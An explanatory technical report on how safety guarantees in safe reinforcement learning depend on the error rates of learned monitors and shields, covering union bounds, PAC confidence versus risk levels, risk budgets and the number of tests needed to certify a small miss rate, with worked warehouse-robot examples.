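# Probabilistic safety guarantees that depend on an imperfect monitor

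## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on a monitor?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as the software that steers a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of its errors can hurt people, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to prevent accidents both during and after training. Many of their methods come with a theorem that gives an upper limit on the probability of an accident. Often the limit holds only if another component, typically a neural network, is accurate to a stated degree. That component may be a classifier that labels actions as dangerous, a model that predicts what happens next, or a perception system that locates obstacles. This report uses "monitor" for all of these, and for any other component that assesses whether a state, action or output is dangerous and whose assessment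 the system acts on.

### Runs, policies and failures

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

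For a robot that carries goods around a warehouse, the state records the positions and speeds of the robot, the shelves and the people. The actions are to accelerate, brake or turn. The transition probabilities cover whatever the robot does not control, such as a wheel that slips or a person who steps out from behind a shelf. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a policy and a starting state, the MDP generates a random sequence of states and actions, called a run. The horizon, H, is the number of steps for which we watch the run.

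A run fails if it enters an unsafe state, such as one in which the robot is touching a person, at any step up to the horizon H. The probability of failure is therefore a property of a policy over the whole horizon, not of a single action. The horizon matters because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, points out, something with a very low probability at any given time will happen eventually if the system runs for long enough. Designers therefore count failures over a mission or the life of a battery.

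### From a known model to a learned monitor

A shield is a monitor that can block an action and substitute another. The agent proposes an action, the shield checks it, and if the check fails, a backup policy takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds such shields for learning agents, including one that controls a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and each opening must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is safe in itself, but three seconds of inflow could add 6 more and fill the tank if there is no outflow.

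The algorithm that computes this kind of shield treats the environment as an opponent that can do anything the model allows. It works backwards from the unsafe states and marks every state from which the opponent could force a failure. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system out of the marked states, which guarantees that the system never fails, whatever policy it follows.

Even this guarantee depends on the model of the environment. In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, the system can break its safety rule only after the environment has done something that the model rules out. If a pipe bursts and 5 litres a second pour in, the tank overflows, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the model ruled out that inflow. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as a key limitation of existing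 shields: their designers fix the model of the environment in advance and assume that it is correct.

Absolute safety is often unattainable, so a probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of failure over the next h steps below a threshold after taking it. In one demonstration, a drone delivers packages among buildings while wind pushes it off course with 5% probability. The drone learned to fly the long way round when the threshold was zero. When the threshold was 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone did.

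The check against that threshold establishes only that a safe continuation exists. The agent may not follow it and can take a small permitted risk at every step, so the threshold does not bound the probability of failure. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that some conflict between guaranteeing safety and allowing every safe policy is unavoidable. Suppose chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers one fatal action and one harmless one, and the permitted probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. Because the shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, it cannot allow every acceptable policy and still exclude the unacceptable one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025),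 in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They attach a risk allowance to each state, which the agent has to divide among the states that might come next. Their method requires knowing the safety-relevant transition probabilities.

In most applications nobody knows these probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Its algorithm counts transitions as the agent explores and can put an interval around each unknown probability. Suppose the interval for the chance of disaster after some action is 10% to 30%, and the application allows at most 20%. A shield that plans for the worst case blocks the action, and one that plans for the best case allows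 it. Either could be wrong, because the true chance could be 12%, which would make the action acceptable, or 28%, which would make it too risky.

An experiment by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, shows how much a filter's method of judging safety can matter. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action leading out of the safe region and no others. They trained a simulated car on two driving tasks with two imperfect stand-ins for that filter. One simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. With this filter, the car committed no violations in any of five repetitions. The other used a neural network trained to score how safe a state is. It let some violations through, though fewer than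 occurred with two methods that had no filter. Oh and colleagues attribute these violations to the network's approximation error. The safety part of their theorem covers the simulating filter but not the network.

### The form of a conditional guarantee

Anyone who wants a theorem about the network has to write its error into the statement. The result looks like this:

> If the monitor's error is at most e, then the probability of failure within H steps is at most f(e).

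The if-clause is the error premise, and the whole sentence is a conditional guarantee. The error e can be a miss rate (the share of dangerous cases that the monitor passes as safe), a distance between predicted and true transition probabilities, or the largest error in an estimated cost. The function f rises with e, but it can be above zero even when e is zero, because a perfect monitor may permit some risk by design and the backup policy may itself fail. If f reaches 1, the bound is vacuous, because no probability can exceed 1. Often f does not depend on the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags as dangerous. A robot can then meet the guarantee with a monitor that blocks every action, even though it never moves and is useless.

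The guarantee in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) explicitly depends on the accuracy of its estimates. The researchers trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone with an algorithm that repeatedly estimates how badly the current policy violates the safety constraint and corrects the policy accordingly. Their theorem bounds the true violation by the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error. More trial runs shrink the sampling error but don't remove the bias. Methods for bounding the bias exist, but the researchers report having no tight characterisation of it for the estimates they used. The experiments also didn't meet the theorem's condition on the number of trial runs. The trained policies broke their constraints far less often than policies from ordinary training, which is good evidence about the policies but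 doesn't supply the missing value of e.

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premise. Whether the premise is true depends on the particular network, so someone has to measure the error, certify it by analysis or assume it. Measuring the error can be harder than proving the result. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey methods that derive guarantees from data and note that the mismatch between a model fitted to data and the true system remains difficult to quantify.

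A monitor's measured miss rate depends on the cases used to test it. If those were staged near-collisions with shelves, a miss rate of 1% is little evidence of how often the monitor will miss people who step out from behind shelves. The test cases have to resemble the ones that the policy will produce. Some theorems also require the error to be small in every state, which an average miss rate cannot establish.

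A premise that was true on the day of the test can also become false later, when the warehouse changes its layout or when the agent keeps learning and starts to propose new actions. The second case is policy-induced shift, in which a change in the agent's policy changes the cases the monitor receives. In either case the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply, so it would not justify the figure f(0.01).

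### Risk level and confidence level

Guarantees that rest on data usually contain two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the system remains safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the probability of remaining safe. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, we have at least 99.9% confidence that the system remains safe at the next step with probability at least 99%.

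The risk level ε is the probability of failure that the guarantee allows while the system runs, here 1% at the next step. The confidence level 1 − δ, here 99.9%, is the probability of drawing a data sample that yields a valid certificate, not the probability that the robot is safe. Suppose a thousand teams each collect their own sample from the same warehouse and derive their own certificate. On average, at most one team will draw a sample so unlucky that its certificate is invalid. The other teams' robots will stay safe at the next step with probability at least 99%. The unlucky team can't tell from its own data that its certificate is invalid, and its robot's probability of failure may be far above 1%. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) also interprets the confidence level as a probability over repeated samplings.

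Roughly speaking, risk also accumulates with each step, while confidence falls with each new dataset. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), the guaranteed probability of K good steps in a row is (1 − ε)^K, which falls as K grows, but the confidence stays at 1 − δ because all K steps rely on the same dataset. Mestres and colleagues draw fresh data for every policy update, so their confidence falls in proportion to the number of updates.

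Raising the confidence level also takes far fewer additional cases than lowering the risk level. The same infinite-time result requires at least (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1) cases, where m grows with the complexity of the certificate. With m = 9 and ε = 0.01, moving from δ = 0.001 to δ = 0.000001 raises the requirement from about 3,400 cases to about 4,800. Halving ε instead doubles it. This helps explain why *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a software toolbox for such guarantees, can describe 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical values for δ, the chance that the guarantee is invalid. A very high confidence level therefore does not imply a low risk level.

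Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the permitted risk, while the two PAC papers use it for the chance of an invalid certificate. *Scen-Opt* calls that chance, rather than its complement, the "confidence level".

### Expected cost and probability of failure

Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms bound an expected cost rather than the probability of failure. In the simplest version, every unsafe step costs 1, and the average total per run must stay within a fixed limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count expected-cost constraints among the most popular formulations, partly because such a cost has the same mathematical structure as a reward, so much the same methods can handle both.

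One inequality connects the two quantities. On any run, the indicator of failure (1 if the run has an unsafe step, 0 if not) is no larger than the number of unsafe steps. Averaging over runs gives

> P(failure) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

A budget that allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run thus caps the probability of failure at 10%. If a run can have only one unsafe step, because a crash ends it, the average equals the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this equality in a proof. Otherwise, the probability can be much lower than the average. An average of 0.1 may come from one run in ten with a single unsafe step, or from one run in a thousand with a hundred of them. A budget of 5 gives no useful bound, since a probability can never exceed 1. Oh and colleagues object to the whole approach because it can permit rare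 but catastrophic failures.

Discounting weakens the connection further. Most algorithms multiply a cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so late accidents count for less than early ones. Mestres and colleagues design a cost for which staying within budget implies a failure probability of at most δ when γ = 1. They show that for smaller γ this ceiling rises to δ times the average of γ^(−t) over the run. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps. Over 500 steps, γ = 0.999 multiplies the ceiling by about 1.3, which is tolerable, but γ = 0.99 multiplies it by about 30, so a 1% target guarantees only a failure probability below about 30%. A tighter budget corrects this but makes the policy more cautious. They still used the expected cost in their experiments, because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning.

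### A robot with a 1% miss rate

The following figures for the warehouse robot are invented. The setting has a precedent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which tested an early probabilistic shield on a warehouse floor plan with several corridors.

At every decision, the robot's policy proposes an action. In 2% of decisions the proposed action is dangerous, meaning that the robot would hit someone or something if it carried out the action. A learned monitor checks each proposal. If it flags the action, a backup policy stops the robot, and we assume for now that braking always works. If it passes the action, the robot carries it out. The monitor's miss rate is 1%, meaning that it passes 1% of dangerous proposals. A run fails if it contains at least one collision.

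The 1% is a share of the dangerous proposals, not all decisions. The 2% describes the policy, and retraining the policy could change both figures. We still need to know how many decisions a run contains and whether one miss makes the next more likely.

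## How does a monitor's miss rate become a probability of failure over a whole run?

Let q be the probability that the warehouse robot's policy proposes a dangerous action at a given decision, here 0.02, and m the monitor's miss rate, here 0.01. A collision requires both a dangerous proposal and a miss, so its probability at that decision is

> q × m = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

or one collision in 5,000 decisions on average. A guarantee concerns a whole run, so we have to extend this figure to H decisions.

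### Adding or multiplying over the run

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never larger than the sum of their probabilities. This rule, known as the union bound or Boole's inequality, gives

> P(failure) ≤ Hqm.

The bound Hqm holds even if one collision changes the chance of another, because counting a run with several collisions more than once can only raise the sum. Hqm is also the average number of collisions per run, so the bound is another form of the earlier inequality between failure and expected cost. If the rates change during the run, the sum of q_t × m_t over the steps replaces Hqm.

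The alternative is to multiply the probabilities of getting through each decision. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, write the exact probability of failure as 1 minus a product, in which each factor is the probability of no collision at that step given no collision so far. If the chance of a collision is qm at every decision, whatever has happened before, then every factor equals 1 − qm and

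> P(failure) = 1 − (1 − qm)^H.

If qm is only an upper limit on that chance, the formula is an upper bound. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the two methods give:

| Decisions | Duration | Union bound | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 2% | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 20% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 8 min 20 s | 100% (vacuous) | 63% |
| 10,000 | 16 min 40 s | 200% (vacuous) | 86% |

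Even with a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous proposals, this robot is therefore likely to hit something within 15 minutes. Keeping the union bound at 1% over 10,000 decisions with the same policy would require a miss rate m of 0.00005, or one miss in 20,000 dangerous proposals.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The product formula assumes that the rates stay the same whatever happened earlier in the run, and often they don't. Suppose the monitor cannot detect a glass partition, and the robot scrapes along it for ten decisions in a row. If all its collisions come in such streaks, the average is still 0.02 collisions per 100-decision run, but only one run in 500 contains a streak. The true probability of failure is therefore 0.2%, while both formulas give about 2%.

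The product formula can also underestimate the probability of failure. If every run of 5,000 decisions contains exactly one collision, at a random moment, the rate per decision is again 0.0002, but every run fails. The union bound is 100%, which is correct here, while the product formula gives 63%.

The union bound becomes looser as collisions cluster more strongly. Patil and Tanaka planned 100 paths for a simulated ground robot among random obstacles and compared several bounds with the results of 100,000 simulations. The union bound was off by 41 percentage points on average. A bound that subtracts the probability of colliding at two successive steps was off by only 10. In the glass partition example, nine of the ten collisions in a streak directly follow another collision, so the correction subtracts 1.8 percentage points from 2% and gives exactly 0.2%. But it requires knowing how often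 misses occur at two successive steps, which can't be calculated from the miss rate alone.

The bound also depends on the length of a step. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers a planner that checks a fixed path for collisions at more and more points. As the number of points grows, the sum of the collision probabilities tends to infinity and the product formula tends to 1, whatever the path's true risk. If our robot decides twenty times a second instead of ten, H doubles for the same route, and the bound doubles too unless qm halves. A miss rate per decision is therefore hard to interpret without the decision frequency.

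Safe reinforcement learning uses the union bound to derive a training target from the allowed probability of failure over a run. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) restates a result that a policy is safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if its average share of unsafe steps is at most δ/H, where H is the number of steps in the run. For δ = 2% and 100 steps, that share is 0.02%, the same figure as in the robot example. A policy can exceed this share and still meet the safety requirement if its unsafe steps are concentrated in a few runs.

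### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the warehouse, 98% of proposals are safe, so a monitor that labels every proposal "safe" is 98% accurate. But its miss rate is 100%, and the robot fails in about 87% of 100-decision runs.

A monitor with a 1% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate is only about 95% accurate, because its false alarms on the many safe proposals outnumber its misses. Yet with this monitor, the robot fails in at most 2% of the same runs. Choosing by accuracy would select the useless monitor instead, because its accuracy is higher.

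If f is the false alarm rate, then

> 1 − accuracy = qm + (1 − q)f.

Accuracy does limit the probability of failure, since qm cannot exceed the monitor's total error rate. But at 98% accuracy this limit is 0.02, the same as the robot's collision rate with no monitor. Accuracy would have to be at least 99.98% to establish the figure of 0.0002 on its own.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If testers stage equal numbers of dangerous and safe proposals, the accuracy of the monitor that labels everything "safe" drops to 50% and the other monitor's accuracy rises to 97%, though neither monitor has changed. The miss rate does not depend on the mix, provided the dangerous cases are of the same kind. The base rate q has to come from runs of the actual policy, because testers choose the proportion of dangerous cases in a staged test.

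*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three separate measures: how much the monitor improves safety, how much hazard remains when it is in use, and how much it reduces the system's performance. For the robot, the natural counterparts are q(1 − m), the dangerous proposals that the monitor stops; qm, the dangerous proposals it lets through; and (1 − q)f, the safe proposals it blocks. The bound on failure uses only qm.

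The m in the bound has to be the monitor's miss rate for the model errors that lead to a crash. Many monitors instead flag inputs that differ from the training data, on the theory that neural networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which applies monitoring to runway detection during landing, distinguishes these from monitors that try to detect the model's errors directly. A model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so a monitor could catch 99% of unfamiliar images and still miss a large share of the errors that lead to a crash. Testing the monitor on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't measure m.

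### Risk budgets

So far the monitor has sorted actions into dangerous and safe. A probabilistic shield instead compares each action's risk with a threshold but, as we saw, a fixed threshold doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. A risk budget solves this by giving each step t an allowance e_t and requiring the allowances to add up to at most e, the risk permitted for the whole run.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, build a shield on this principle. When the agent's task policy proposes an action, the shield works out the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy forever. If the result is below e_t, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action for that step. Their Theorem 1 reads, in the notation used here:

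> If the backup policy fails with probability below e from every initial state, and e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + … ≤ e, then the shielded agent fails with probability at most e.

The proof, presented as an induction, uses the last step t at which the task policy acted. If the task policy never acted, the backup policy was in control throughout, and the premise about the initial states limits the risk to e. Otherwise, the shield checked at step t that the risk from then on was below e_t. The union bound limits the risk before step t to e_0 + … + e_(t−1), so the total is at most e.

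That last step has a gap, because it leaves out the risk of failure under the backup policy before the task policy first acts. Take e = 10% and an allowance of 5% for each of the first two steps. At the first step, the shield rejects the proposal, and the backup policy's action fails with probability 9%. If the agent survives, it reaches a state from which the backup policy would never fail. There the shield permits a task action with a risk of 4.9%. Every premise of the theorem holds, but the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 13.5%.

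The theorem needs a slightly stricter premise. Let r be the probability that the agent would eventually fail if the backup policy took over now and stayed in control, with r = 1 once the agent has failed. While the backup policy acts, r stays the same on average. A permitted task action raises r by less than e_t on average. The probability of failure is therefore at most r_0 + e_0 + e_1 + …, where r_0 is the initial value of r. The published premises allow this sum to approach 2e, so the designer should require it to be at most e. For a robot that starts at a standstill and whose brakes always work, r_0 is zero and the theorem holds as published.

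Goodall and Belardinelli point out that their proof works for any task policy, which is a considerable advantage over Hqm because q describes one particular policy. However, the shield must correctly determine whether each action's risk is below its allowance. It can compute the risk exactly when the transition probabilities are known, and otherwise has to estimate it.

It isn't hard to see what an imperfect check would cost. Suppose the policy proposes an action that exceeds its allowance in a share q of decisions, and the shield wrongly permits a share m of those. Until the first wrong permission, the agent behaves exactly as it would under a shield that makes no such mistake. With r_0 = 0, this gives

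> P(failure) ≤ e + Hqm.

For e = 1% and 100 decisions with the robot's rates, the bound is 1% + 2% = 3%. The bound again depends on the policy's own rate q, so the guarantee no longer covers every task policy.

There is also the matter of how to divide the budget. For a run of T steps, the simplest choice is e/T each, which for e = 1% and 10,000 steps allows one in a million per step. An endless run needs allowances that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

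> e_t = 6e / (π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly e because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The first step receives 61% of the budget, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. Late in the run, the shield permits only actions with practically no risk. A learned estimate with a fixed margin of error cannot certify even those, because the margin eventually exceeds the allowance.

Goodall and Belardinelli write that the uniform split is also too cautious in most cases, and they describe a running budget as an alternative. An action's estimated risk includes future dangers that later checks also cover, so deducting all of it from the budget would count those dangers twice. They instead deduct only the probability of failing at the current step and rescale the remaining budget for runs that survive it.

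Theorem 1 does not cover this running budget, because the allowances no longer add up to e, and the total risk can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10% and an action is equally likely to lead to a state where the backup policy fails 16% of the time or to one where it never fails. The action's risk is 8%, so the shield permits it, and deducts nothing because the action cannot cause an immediate failure. If the agent lands in the harmless state, it may take another action with an 8% risk. The agent reaches that state half the time, so the second action adds 4%, bringing the total to 12%. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by dividing the allowance among the possible next states, though Goodall and Belardinelli note that this makes the agent's choice of actions more complex and harder to optimise.

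### Combining errors from different sources

A system may depend on several uncertain judgements at once. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) studied a motorised arm that must keep a pole balanced upright. Before each experiment, a random number generator determined which of two weights, if either, was attached to the pole. The right controller settings depended on the weight, which the system could judge only from a photograph.

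A classifier estimates the probability of each weight and a margin of error for that estimate. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds a threshold p_safe, the system accepts the classifier's answer. If not, it moves the arm with a controller already known to be safe and compares the recorded motion with earlier recordings to identify the weight. An existing algorithm called SafeOpt then tunes the controller, trying only settings that its confidence bounds indicate are safe. The theorem states that an experiment is safe with probability at least

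> (1 − δ_safe) × p_safe × (1 − δ_class) × (1 − δ_MMD).

The factors are probabilities of different kinds:

| Factor | What has to be true | Where the chance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − δ_safe | SafeOpt's confidence bounds are valid | noise in the measurements used for tuning |
| p_safe | the weight is the one the classifier names | the current experiment, given its photograph |
| 1 − δ_class | the classifier's margins of error are valid | the labels in its training data |
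| 1 − δ_MMD | identification by motion gives the right weight | the recorded motions |

Thus p_safe refers to runs, whereas δ_safe and δ_class refer to data. When the system identifies the weight afresh, δ_MMD is a risk in the current experiment, and the proof needs neither p_safe nor δ_class. When the system relies on the classifier, δ_MMD refers to the training labels produced by earlier identifications.

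With p_safe = 0.8, the value used in the simulations, and an illustrative 0.01 for each δ, the product is 77.6% for a single experiment. Over ten experiments, the 20% risks from the classifier alone add up to 200%, so the union bound gives no guarantee. The risk from the training data does not accumulate, because all ten experiments share those data.

Multiplying by p_safe is justified because the weight in a new experiment is drawn at random, independently of the training data. It is less clear that the other factors can be multiplied, since Baumann and Schön give no argument that their data conditions fail independently. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine monitors of the conditions behind a safety proof, and their product rule explicitly assumes that the conditions are independent and the monitors perfectly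 calibrated. Without independence, the union bound still guarantees that all three data conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ_safe − δ_class − δ_MMD. Multiplying that by p_safe gives 77.60% instead of 77.62%, so for small δ the unproved independence assumption barely changes the result.

A larger problem is that the proof assumes SafeOpt's guarantee holds whenever the classifier identifies the current weight correctly. SafeOpt also relies on measurements from earlier experiments, and its original guarantee assumes that the weight was known in each of them. If the classifier misidentified the weight in an earlier experiment, SafeOpt recorded that measurement with the wrong weight. The factor 1 − δ_safe therefore depends on the whole history of classifications, but the product doesn't include that dependence.

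In the experiments, the pole never fell. In a simulation of 1,000 iterations, the full method had no failures, compared with 55 for SafeOpt when it ignored the weights. These results are better than the theorem guarantees, but they don't show that its assumptions held. To be guaranteed to tell the lighter weight from no weight, Baumann and Schön would have needed about 350,000 data points from each recording, and they had 2,500. The classifier's margins also depend on an assumed limit on the RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the true probabilities are. Baumann and Schön set this limit at 2 after estimating it on a different, synthetic problem.

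SafeOpt needs a similar limit for the functions it tunes. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive one from what they usually know about a system, and their simulations show that an invalid limit leads to significant safety violations. They also report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced SafeOpt's valid confidence bounds with a rule of thumb. This voids the guarantee, so a figure such as δ_safe = 0.01 from the theorem does not apply to the software. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly remedies this with an algorithm that estimates the norm from data and a safety proof that accounts for the estimation.

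## How is a miss rate measured, and how many tests does a small one need?

To measure a miss rate, engineers run the monitor on held-out cases known to be dangerous and count how many it passes as safe. Held-out cases are ones that nobody used to train the monitor or set its alarm threshold. If the monitor misses k of n cases, k/n estimates its miss rate m. But an error premise states an upper limit on m, and m can be higher than k/n. For example, a monitor that missed none of 50 cases may still miss one of the next 50.

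### From a count of misses to an upper limit

The exact binomial interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, turns the count into such a limit. At a confidence level of 95%, the upper limit is the largest miss rate at which k or fewer misses in n independent cases would still have a 5% probability. With no misses the calculation is short. A monitor with miss rate m catches all n cases with probability (1 − m)^n, and this falls to 5% when m is about

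> 3/n,

because ln 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Each miss in the test raises the limit and with it the number of cases needed:

| Misses found | Upper limit on m | Cases to show m ≤ 1% | Cases to show m ≤ 0.01% | Cases to show m ≤ 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | 47,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
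| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | 78,000 | 155,000 |

The warehouse robot needs a miss rate of at most 0.005% for a 1% bound over 10,000 decisions. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, its engineers would need to test the monitor on about 60,000 dangerous cases without a miss. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 138,000.

The robot's usual policy makes 60,000 dangerous proposals in about 3 million decisions, or 300 runs of 10,000 decisions each. But 299 independent runs without a collision would show, with the same confidence and without using q, m or the union bound, that the probability of failure per run is at most 1%. Measuring the miss rate on naturally occurring cases therefore saves no data. Measuring it is useful when engineers can take dangerous cases from simulations, recordings or staged scenes, because they can then test the monitor without risking a collision.

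The cases also have to be independent. A robot that makes ten decisions a second sees almost the same scene from one decision to the next, so ten dangerous proposals on the way to one shelf provide little more evidence than one. If each danger lasts ten decisions, the engineers should count 60,000 separate dangers, not 60,000 decisions.

### Certifying a monitor on the data that shaped it

The rule of three fails if engineers also used the test cases to choose the monitor. Suppose they train 25 monitors and keep one that misses none of the n cases. By the union bound, if each monitor has at most a 0.2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of the 25 does so is at most 5%. Using the stricter 0.2% threshold raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3.0/n to 6.2/n. But training a neural network amounts to choosing among infinitely many settings of its weights, so the candidates can't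 be counted. Statistical learning theory replaces the count with a measure of how much freedom there was in that choice.

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) use a measure of this kind, called a PAC-Bayes bound. One of their monitors watches a small drone's depth images, 20 a second, and predicts whether the drone will hit an obstacle. If it raises an alarm, the drone stops and lands. They count whole runs, each in a randomly drawn obstacle field, because the runs are independent, while images within a run resemble one another. The monitor makes an error if it gives no warning before a crash or raises an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. Counting runs also removes the factor H, because the probability of a crash is the policy's own crash rate times the miss rate per run, provided the emergency stop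 works.

The method trains a probability distribution over networks and draws one network from it. Before the certifying data come in, the designer fixes a "prior" distribution, and training on those data then produces a "posterior". With confidence 1 − δ over the N training runs,

> true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. Memorising the training data would move the posterior a long way, which would loosen the bound. For the drone, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated obstacle fields and the posterior on another 10,000. They also trained monitors for a robot arm that picks up mugs, using three policies of different quality.

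| Task | Policy's failure rate without the monitor | Bound on the monitor's total error | Error in simulation | Error on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Arm, medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
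| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |

The bounds are close to the simulated errors. In one case the error on the real robot was slightly above the bound. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials and to differences between simulated and real camera images. Neither explanation can be checked with 30 trials, and the theorem covers the real robot only if real and simulated environments come from the same distribution.

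The total error includes missed failures, so the 12.8% bound also limits the drone's crashes to 12.8% of runs, about half as many as without the monitor. The same bound would be useless for a policy that crashes in 1% of runs. Even if KL and the training error were both zero, the margin would still be 2 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 95% confidence. Farid and colleagues say that statistical methods in general have this limitation, and that a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may require a very large number of training runs.

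Their second theorem bounds misses and false alarms separately. Total error has the same weakness as accuracy. In one of their simple examples, the predictor that minimises total error never predicts a failure once 87.5% of runs succeed. Bounding the miss rate separately needs more data, because the bound divides the PAC-Bayes margin by the share of runs that fail. With 10,000 runs, a quarter of them failures, and 95% confidence, their formula adds at least 13 percentage points to the miss rate seen in training. They plot these bounds as curves and say the observed rates match them closely. On the real drone, the monitor missed none of the 11 runs that would have ended in a crash, but the exact binomial interval still includes a miss rate of 24%.

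*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) certifies a different kind of monitor, a learned safe set. To check an action, the shield simulates the backup policy N times, with random disturbances, from the state the action would lead to. It then draws a box around the simulated states at each future step. It permits the action only if every box fits inside the safe region and the last one also fits inside a region where a simple controller can keep the system stable.

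A box is also a classifier, since it sorts states into "inside" and "outside", and it has made no errors on the N simulated states. How often a new state will fall outside depends on the flexibility of boxes as a family. Learning theory measures this by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For a state with n variables, Li and Bastani's lemma says that a box contains a new state with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence level 1 − δ, if

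> N ≥ (n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε².

Their proof takes the VC dimension of boxes to be n, but the correct value is 2n. In one dimension a box is an interval, and an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, so the dimension is at least 2. Their experiments used N = 1,500. For the experiment with a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, the lemma as printed gives an ε of about 15% at 95% confidence, and the corrected version gives 20%. That is the risk for a single step, so the union bound over five steps reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

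A direct argument gives a much better result. A box in n dimensions has 2n sides. Consider, at each side of the distribution, the outermost strip that has probability ε/2n. If at least one simulated state falls in every strip, the box leaves out at most ε in total. By the union bound, the chance that some strip stays empty is at most 2n × e^(−Nε/2n), so it is enough to have

> N ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ).

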